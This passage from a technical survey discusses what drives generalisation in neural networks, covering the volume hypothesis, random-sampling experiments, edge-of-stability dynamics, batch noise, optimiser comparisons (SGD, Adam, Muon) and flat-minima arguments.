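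Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions found by SGD with those sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits from 10,000 images. A function here meant a labelling of 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. The researchers trained a million networks with SGD, drew a million samples from the approximate posterior, and counted how often each labelling appeared.

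The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Similar correlations appeared for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several optimisers related to SGD, such as Adam. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser makes only second-order differences.

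The posterior in this comparison came from a Gaussian process, because guess and check would be infeasible with 10,000 images. As a network with random weights becomes infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. This approximation leaves out whatever finite networks gain by learning features.

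The Gaussian process approximation also changes what counts as fitting the data. In the main experiment, it had to match numerical targets of −1 and +1, which is stricter than getting each label right. In the two-weight network, with weights of standard deviation 1, requiring only the right label (w₁ > 0) gives the output 1 on (1, 1) in 75% of cases, while requiring the exact target (w₁ = 1) gives it in 84%. Some of the experiments with cross-entropy loss used only the labels, but they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, and the agreement was looser.

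The small test set is another reason for caution. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is roughly the product of one probability per image. Two methods that misclassify the same few images at similar rates will therefore give similar probabilities to whole labellings. That agreement is real, but it concerns some difficult digits rather than 10³⁰ separate functions. It also does not extend to every method with a similar error rate. Sampling from the neural tangent kernel gave an average error of 1.69%, but about a third of SGD's probability fell on labellings that this sampling never produced.

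### The volume hypothesis

Actually guessing and checking weights is feasible only with very small training sets. A random labelling matches 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about four billion, and random networks succeed about as rarely. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly.

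The randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalised much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume, so almost any search method is likely to find one. Huang and colleagues (2020) had anticipated this idea in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained one network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and all thirteen resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model.

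Matching networks by training loss is the contentious step. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss, so Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer before sorting the networks into bins by loss. SGD usually finds networks in the low-loss bins, but guess and check rarely does. According to Chiang's slides on the paper, SGD would do far better without the bins. The binned comparison shows that solutions with equal loss generalise similarly, but SGD may still be better at finding solutions that generalise well.

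Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the initialisation was a second problem. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because scaling a layer of a ReLU network without constant terms does not affect its classifications.

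Large initial weights make SGD stop early because they produce large outputs. Once the network classifies all 16 images correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradient nearly vanishes, so training stops with the decision boundary close to some of the examples. The two-weight network behaves the same way. Gradient descent on the example (1, 0) changes only w₁. If the weights start small, long training with the logistic loss makes w₁ larger than |w₂|, and nearly every run outputs 1 on (1, 1). If they start very large, the half of the runs that begin with w₁ > 0 barely move. The other half begin with w₁ < 0 and stall just above zero, where the sign of w₂ decides the output. Overall, 62.5% of the runs with very large initial weights output 1, compared with 75% for guess and check.

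How much credit the architecture deserves in Peleg and Hein's experiment depends on whether one compares accuracies or error rates. With 16 images and no optimiser, guess and check reaches 82.8% accuracy, about 70% of the way from chance (50%) to SGD's 96.3%. But it makes more than four times as many errors as SGD.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, as did the fraction of random networks that fitted the data. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check also improves with width, but only among networks in the same loss bin. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with the original normalisation, but accuracy within a bin fell with width when they normalised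 by the network's steepest response to a change in the input, which relates more closely to the margin. Extra depth never helped guess and check and usually did not help SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to training sets of the size they used, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

### Counting solutions instead of guessing them

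Physicists have methods for measuring volumes that are far too small to find by random sampling. They describe a system by its density of states, which is the number of configurations (or the volume they fill) at each energy. The logarithm of that number is the entropy. For a neural network, the configurations are the weight settings, and the useful quantity is the volume of settings with a given training and test performance. The volume hypothesis holds for a network and dataset if, among settings with near-perfect training performance, those with high test accuracy fill the largest volume.

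An early study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that the highest-entropy states of a small network had much higher test accuracy than typical trained networks, and that their accuracy increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks by simulating the weights as if they were moving particles. At low training loss, the most common weight settings generally matched or beat carefully tuned SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared at a width of 1,000. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in arithmetic tasks that produce grokking. An optimiser based on the same sampling method avoided the delay before generalisation and found solutions that generalised despite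 large weight norms, which fits the evidence that grokking does not require the norm to fall.

These findings seem to contradict Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the difference, and they test this with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Their networks have binary weights (−1 or +1). The smallest network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible weight settings. They aim to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that give training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

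They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that corrects itself as it goes:

1. Start with the guess that g is the same for every combination.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current combination by a factor greater than 1.
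5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue, until it is almost exactly 1.

If one combination is currently estimated to have a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk accepts a proposed move from the rarer combination to the more common one with probability 1/1000, and always accepts the reverse move. It therefore visits rare combinations as often as common ones and can count the networks in both. The longest run took 645 hours and used several copies of the walk, which covered overlapping ranges of accuracy.

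Among networks that fit all the training data, the number at each test accuracy falls off steeply on both sides of a peak, so guess and check would almost always find a network close to the peak. The table compares the test accuracy at the peak with that of full-batch gradient descent for the smallest network. The last column divides the error rate of guess and check by that of gradient descent.

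| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

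Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally diminishes as the training set grows. The accuracy gap in percentage points does shrink by about half or more from 30 to 600 images on both datasets, including for a deeper and a wider network. But this gap has to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage grows. The ratio also rises for the other two networks. On Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three, which supports their conclusion.

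The ratio also depends on the training method. For the smallest network on MNIST, it falls from 1.6 to 1.4 when training uses small batches instead of the full training set. That is partly because small-batch training did worse there, reaching only 81.7% with 600 images, and its results varied a lot between runs. Gradient descent is also not well suited to these networks, because a binary weight cannot change by a small step. The experiments used a standard workaround that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, updates the copy, and uses only its sign in the network. The same comparison in ordinary networks could give a higher or lower ratio.

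On both datasets, random sampling with 600 training images does worse than gradient descent with 300. At this size, switching from random sampling to gradient descent still improves performance more than doubling the data does.

Dataset size alone cannot reconcile the earlier studies, even if gradient descent's advantage does fade with more data. Pakman and colleagues place the work of Yang and colleagues in the high-sample regime, but its MNIST experiment used only 250 training images. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues still find gradient descent 16.6 points ahead. Network size is a more promising explanation. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' smallest network had more than 250 per image at 300 images. This would fit with the finding that the high-entropy advantage is greatest in narrow networks. Yang and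 colleagues also looked at weight settings with low training loss, whereas Peleg and Hein accepted any network that got the labels right, by however small a margin. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower loss generalise better, so this difference favours random sampling in Yang and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

### Why random networks can generalise at all

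A short calculation shows why guess and check can work with far fewer examples than weights. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the target function exactly. Any such draw fits every training set, so the probability of fitting is at least p. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Among the networks that fit, the expected share with an error of ε or more is therefore at most

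(1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

Suppose p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far too small to find the target by guessing. About 700 examples are still enough to bring the share of networks with more than 10% error below 1%. The number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), and the number of weights affects it only through p.

It remains to show that p is not too small. In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues did this for networks whose weights take a limited set of values, using the redundancy of large networks. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output, giving 101,000 weights, and five hidden units are enough to compute the target. A draw computes the target if five particular units have the right weights (505 in all) and the other 995 units have an output weight of zero. The incoming weights of those 995 units can take any values because nothing they compute reaches the output, so only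 1,500 of the 101,000 weights have to be right. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, p is at least 3⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, and the number of examples needed is proportional to 1,500 rather than 101,000.

This argument fails for continuous weights because the probability of drawing exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, repair it by showing that all the weights can vary slightly around such a solution without changing the function much. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d can compute the target, a random interpolating network of width W and depth D has an error of order wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the larger network has about nine million weights. The bound is much better than one based on counting weights, but it is still vacuous for training sets as small as those in the guess-and-check experiments,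 so it cannot explain their results in detail.

Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. The random network then has to fit the errors too, but the bound still shows that it generalises if the errors are few enough. When a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is of the order of that fraction times W. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is therefore useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

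These upper bounds on the error of random sampling do not rule out that gradient descent does better, and in matrix factorisation it does. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), by Alexander and colleagues, proves that guess and check generalises worse as the factors become wider, and that with wide factors it does worse than gradient descent. When there are two factors with independent Gaussian entries, each entry of their product is a sum over the columns of the factors. With many columns, these sums behave like independent Gaussians, so the known entries of the matrix carry no information about the hidden ones. Gradient descent from small initial weights can still recover a low-rank matrix, as described earlier.

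Alexander and colleagues also prove that guess and check improves with depth. This makes sense because one singular value usually dominates a product of many random matrices, so random draws are already close to rank one. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, and Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects. The three studies also disagree about width, which harms guess and check in matrix factorisation, makes almost no difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and mostly helps in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. The effect of architecture on random sampling evidently depends on the task.

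### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also object on conceptual grounds that the volume hypothesis restates simplicity bias in a less useful form. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the correct answers for new inputs, which the training data do not determine. In the two-weight network, the solutions that output 1 on (1, 1) fill three quarters of the available volume. With the same network, training example and volumes, most of the volume generalises well if the right answer is 1 and badly if it is 0. Simplicity bias is a property of the parameter-function map, which one can measure before choosing a task. It implies that large volumes will generalise well when the target is simple by the relevant measure.

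Volume is also measured relative to a chosen distribution of the weights. The choice makes little difference for ReLU networks, but in the tanh networks above, a wider distribution moved most of the volume from simple functions to complex ones. Related work that measures the volume around one trained network or uses the prior to derive generalisation bounds also relies on a chosen distribution.

The objection does not refute all of the volume hypothesis. Chiang and colleagues also meant it to explain why SGD succeeds, which requires SGD to find solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Whether SGD does this is an empirical question that simplicity bias does not settle. If it does, training networks that have already passed guess and check should leave their average test accuracy about the same. Peleg and Hein tested this with 16 training images and a standard scale of initial weights.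 SGD improved almost every network, and afterwards the networks were indistinguishable in loss and accuracy from those that SGD had trained from an ordinary random start.

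## Experiments that change the step size, the noise and the optimiser

While random sampling removes the optimiser, other experiments keep the architecture, data and loss fixed and vary the step size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient, or the rule that turns gradients into updates. If the trained networks then differ, the change must be responsible, but it is harder to tell which part of it mattered because changing one setting usually alters several things at once.

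### How curvature limits the step size

The sharpness of a loss at a given setting of the weights is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction.

The one-weight loss ½λe², where e is the weight's signed distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature, has gradient λe, so a gradient descent step of size η turns an error of e into (1 − ηλ)e. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight overshoots but still converges. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and grows without limit. The weight converges only if λ is below 2/η, which is 20 here. In a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so gradient descent diverges when the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue)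 exceeds 2/η.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that, contrary to this reasoning, successful training does not keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on all the training data and so has no batch noise. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its sharpness rose steadily while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness eventually reached this threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

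However, training did not diverge. For the rest of the run the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. The loss often rose for a few steps but fell in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also changed the step size partway through a run. After 6,000 steps at η = 2/200 they cut it to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately started rising again until training was back at the edge of stability, now with a limit of 300.

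When a standard image network (a VGG) was trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To avoid ever reaching the edge, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps, and the limit on the sharpness was 12.5. So the theorems that assume infinitely small steps describe a path through regions much too sharp for practical full-batch training to stay in.

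With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the loss flattens out as the network becomes confident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Nobody has explained why it happens. In SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a value predictable from the settings, although larger steps and smaller batches both lower it.

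### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. The mechanism appears in the two-weight loss ½sx², where the weight x oscillates and the weight s is the curvature along x. The gradient with respect to s is ½x², so every step lowers s, and larger swings in x lower it faster. Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and training starts at x = 1 and s = 25, above the stability limit of 2/η = 20. In seven steps the size of x grows to about 9.2, while s falls to 16.7. The swings then die out, and s settles near 10.4.

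In a general loss, the same effect comes from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which the usual analysis leaves out. If the weights are displaced by x along the most curved direction, this term adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where S(θ) is the sharpness. An oscillating optimiser therefore also performs gradient descent on the sharpness.

Adding a term −2s to the toy loss imitates progressive sharpening, because the loss now falls as the sharpness s rises, provided x is small. Each step changes s by η(2 − ½x²), so s grows while |x| is below 2 and shrinks while it is above 2. If training starts at s = 20 and x = 2, x flips between 2 and −2 and s stays at 20. From other starting points the system cycles. The sharpness rises past the limit, which makes the oscillation in x grow until it pushes the sharpness back down, and then the oscillation shrinks again.

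Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to the path of the constrained problem of minimising L(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ 2/η. Their analysis covers the case where only one Hessian eigenvalue has reached the limit. In practice several often reach it, and their oscillations then affect one another, often chaotically.

### Central flows

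Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid that difficulty by describing only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the limit, their central flow is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)],

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. They do not need to follow the oscillation to find σ², because only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

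σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

In the toy loss this gives σ² = 4, which matches the swings between 2 and −2. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². When none are, the penalty disappears and the equation becomes gradient flow.

The central flow closely predicts the path of gradient descent in many small networks. Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the two on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a recurrent network, using a subset of CIFAR-10 or a sorting task. In one run with η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the limit around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed near gradient descent's weights through both events, while gradient flow drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. Barrett and Dherin's squared-gradient penalty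 improved slightly on gradient flow below the limit but failed at the edge of stability.

The approximation gets worse with very large steps, with ReLU units, and often with cross-entropy loss, so it is least reliable in some of the most common settings. The derivation is informal and does not cover momentum or batch noise, and the calculations take too much compute for large networks.

Within those limits, the central flow is unusually explicit about what the step size does. The step size sets the speed of training, and it also changes the path by setting the boundary S(θ) ≤ 2/η. The curvature penalty has no fixed strength, because σ² takes whatever value holds the sharpness at the boundary. The penalty keeps training out of the sharpest regions but does not rank the remaining solutions, so it is not a function R(θ) that ranks all interpolating solutions. The theory also does not specify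 which functions satisfy the bound, so it cannot predict what a network will do on a new input.

The same approach works for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp gives each weight its own step size, and the limit applies to the curvature after this rescaling. Cohen, Damian and colleagues switched off the curvature penalty in the RMSProp flow and found that the flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, the penalty slows training.

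### Large and small batches

In SGD, smaller batches give noisier gradients. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used Adam to train six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but test accuracy was always lower with the large batches.

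They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the trained weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights. This measure is closely related to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian but takes much less computation.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness measure, small batch | Sharpness measure, large batch |
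|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 13 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues concluded that noise pushes training out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which generalise better. Their experiment shows that batch size affected which solution training found. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because sharpness and test accuracy changed together and nobody varied sharpness alone.

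Batch size also changes the number of updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the generalisation gap between small and large batches to the smaller number of updates with large batches, and found that adjusting this number could remove the gap entirely. The survey also cites ImageNet work that used batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy. That work increased the step size in proportion to the batch size and warmed it up gradually. Other researchers still found a gap after extensive tuning, so the question remained open for very large batches.

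### Training without batch noise

The largest possible batch is the whole training set. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to make full-batch training match SGD on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with residual connections). They changed the procedure in stages:

| Procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy (%) |
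|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, otherwise as for SGD | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training with a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Also clipping the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Also a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Same, with the penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds 0.25, which prevents very long steps when training becomes unstable. Geiping and colleagues divided the training data into fixed blocks and penalised the average squared norm of the blocks' gradients. This penalty is the SGD version of the squared-gradient term from the section on penalties, and it discourages solutions where the blocks' gradients are large but cancel out.

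Most of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. With longer training and clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, and the gap fell to less than two points. The full-batch network still made 43% more errors than the SGD network, and this remaining gap is better evidence of a difference in inductive bias. The penalty and the larger step size together closed this gap. Adding the penalty to SGD hardly helped (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has a similar bias.

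The images in these runs still had random crops and flips. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training on the enlarged dataset reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. It may still be the reason ordinary SGD generalises, since full-batch training needed a penalty designed to imitate its effect. Not every kind of noise was enough, as adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient gave 61.41% and multiplying the gradient by random factors gave 79.25%. The similar accuracy of SGD and full-batch training also doesn't show that they learn the same function.

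### Large steps and sparse features

Noise and step size can also work together. Many training schedules start with a large step size and reduce it later. At the large step size, the training loss soon stops falling. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, found that staying longer on this plateau improved generalisation.

They trained a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, without weight decay or any other explicit regulariser. In the basic setting on CIFAR-100, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They also measured the average share of units in a layer that were active on a given image, counting a group of highly correlated units as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones.

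Their explanation starts with the noise in SGD, which depends on the errors on individual examples and fades as the loss approaches zero. Large steps keep the loss high, so the noise stays strong. In a diagonal linear network, the noise in each weight is proportional to the size of its partner weight, which tends to shrink weights that aren't needed to fit the data. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability has a similar effect. The average stays the same, but multiplying once by each leaves 0.75 of the original, so after many steps the number is almost always tiny.

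Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in a diagonal linear network with 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered, and 80 training examples. SGD found a sparse solution with large steps but not with small ones. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not in general find the sparsest solution either. In a small three-layer ReLU network, longer plateaus gave sparser features and lower test loss. All the schedules ended with the same training loss, about 0.001, so a worse fit to the training data cannot explain the difference.

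Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparsity causes the better generalisation in their deep networks. A larger step size may instead help mainly by moving training out of the lazy regime, since with small steps the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random initial values.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

Optimisers are harder to compare than step sizes because they often reach different training losses in the same time. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon was ahead of SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 until the step size fell at epoch 80, but both ended with almost the same training loss and about 91.5% test accuracy. In the same paper, a language model with 1.34 billion weights, trained on a billion tokens, reached a validation loss of 3.22 with Muon but only 6.22 with SGD. That difference is large in practice, but it is weak evidence about inductive bias because SGD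 had not learned the training data nearly as well.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, used a routing task from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues that both kinds of optimiser can fit perfectly. A linear network connects seven input sources to seven output sources through one shared 64-by-64 hidden layer. Each input source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network must map each number to the same target vector whatever the source. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output source, and the hidden layer is large enough to memorise those 14 separately.

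SGD learned a shared representation and gave the right answers for the 35 unseen combinations. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the unseen ones. The hidden layer trained with SGD had a rank of about 4, the smallest that the task allows, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent had a much higher effective rank. The order of learning explains the difference. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns one singular value at a time, as described earlier, so it passes through low-rank solutions first. Spectral gradient descent increases all the singular values at the same speed. Dragutinović and colleagues also report that a two-layer transformer extrapolated to related but unseen data when they trained it with SGD, but not with full Muon.

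Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come to a more favourable view of Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and language models of 124 and 354 million weights on web text. Muon's models did better than Adam's on corrupted inputs and after adaptation to new tasks, and in the image experiments they also beat SGD's. The hidden states of Muon's models had a higher effective rank, meaning that they spread information over more directions. In the routing task, however, high rank was a sign of memorisation. The extra directions can help a network that must adapt to unknown tasks, but they hinder one that must discover a single shared rule.

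Which optimiser does better can change even within one task. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST image, and its position indicated the digit. When the pixel and the digit later disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD reached the higher peak digit-only accuracy during training when the added pixel was faint, but Muon did when it was brighter. SGD learns the dominant feature first, so its bias helps only if that feature is the right one.

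Some of these differences remain after tuning. Ruan and colleagues used the same hyperparameter search for each optimiser and still found that Muon had an advantage in robustness and transfer. But they matched the amount of training, not the training loss, so part of the advantage could come from a better fit. They also prove that Muon has a larger margin and a higher effective rank than Adam or gradient descent at equal training loss, but only in a simplified one-layer classifier. The routing task compares solutions with equal fit, but uses a linear network and a simplified optimiser. None of these studies compares well-tuned optimisers at equal training loss in large language models, and Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train such models effectively.

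An optimiser's effect may also depend on which optimiser trained the model earlier. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) suggests that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning can disrupt what the model has learned, because the two favour weights with different structure (as the margin theorems for linear classifiers also imply). A comparison that starts from an Adam-trained model could therefore put Muon at a disadvantage it would not have if training started from random weights.

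### Settings that change together

Suppose an experimenter studies batch noise on CIFAR-10 by raising the batch size from 128 to 5,000. Over 300 passes through the data, this reduces the number of updates from 117,000 to 3,000. Keeping the number of updates the same would require 39 times as many passes. The noise depends roughly on the step size divided by the batch size, so the experimenter could instead keep the noise constant by multiplying the step size by 39. But raising the step size from 0.1 to 3.9 would lower the full-batch stability limit from 20 to about 0.5. Changing the batch size therefore always changes at least one of the noise, the number of updates, the number of passes and the stability limit.

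Weight decay adds another complication because it acts at every update. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, a weight that the data do not affect shrinks by 0.005% per step. It has 86% of its original size after 3,000 updates and 0.3% after 117,000. The same coefficient therefore regularises the longer run much more strongly.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running estimate as the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay separately. With Muon, decay of strength c limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix. An update of size η adds at most η to the norm, while the decay removes ηc times the norm, so the norm cannot stay above 1/c. Momentum also changes the largest curvature at which training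 is stable, which rises from 2/η to 3.8/η with the standard form of momentum and a coefficient of 0.9.

Details of the architecture can look like effects of noise. Geiping and colleagues found that SGD was slightly less accurate when the batches stayed the same in every pass than when they were reshuffled (95.25% against 95.70%). Most of the benefit of reshuffling came through batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using the other examples in the batch. The difference nearly vanished when they replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each example separately.

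Geiping and colleagues also found that the effect of one setting can change sign when another changes. Doubling the step size of full-batch training reduced accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75% without the gradient penalty, but raised it from 94.70% to 95.54% with the penalty. Whether full-batch training beat SGD also depended on how SGD was tuned, so a comparison using only SGD's default settings would suggest that batch noise is harmful. Without crops or flips, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning.

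## Flatness, compressed size and generalisation bounds as explanations

Researchers use many quantities to explain how well a trained network generalises. One is sharpness, which was associated with lower test accuracy in the batch-size experiments. Others are norms of the weights, the volume of the low-loss region around them, and the size of the compressed model. All of them describe the result of training, so it is hard to tell whether a quantity explains generalisation or is only a by-product.

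### The case for flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about the same. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that they, like Hinton and van Camp in 1993, expected flat minima to generalise well because their weights take less information to specify. For a weight between −1 and 1, this takes about 10 bits if the loss stays low only within 0.001 of the trained value, but about 3.3 bits if it stays low within 0.1. A network that needs few bits can store little about the chance details of its training set.

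Huang and colleagues compared thirteen training methods on one network and gave a geometric argument for the same conclusion. Small changes in the weights move the decision boundary. If such changes leave the training loss low, no training example can lie very close to the boundary, so the classifier has a wide margin.

### The rescaling argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, the model f(x) = b·max(0, ax), trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, has loss ½(ab − 1)² when its weights a and b are positive. Every positive pair with ab = 1 fits the example and computes the same function. But the sharpness at such a pair is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

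The same rescaling works in any ReLU network without constant terms. If we multiply the weights of one layer by c > 0 and divide those of the next layer by c, the function stays the same, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In deep networks it can increase many eigenvalues at once. It can also change the sharpness measure that Keskar and colleagues used in the batch-size experiments, without changing the function.

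Measuring flatness by volume has the same problem. In the two-weight model, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows as a grows, but its total area is infinite, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

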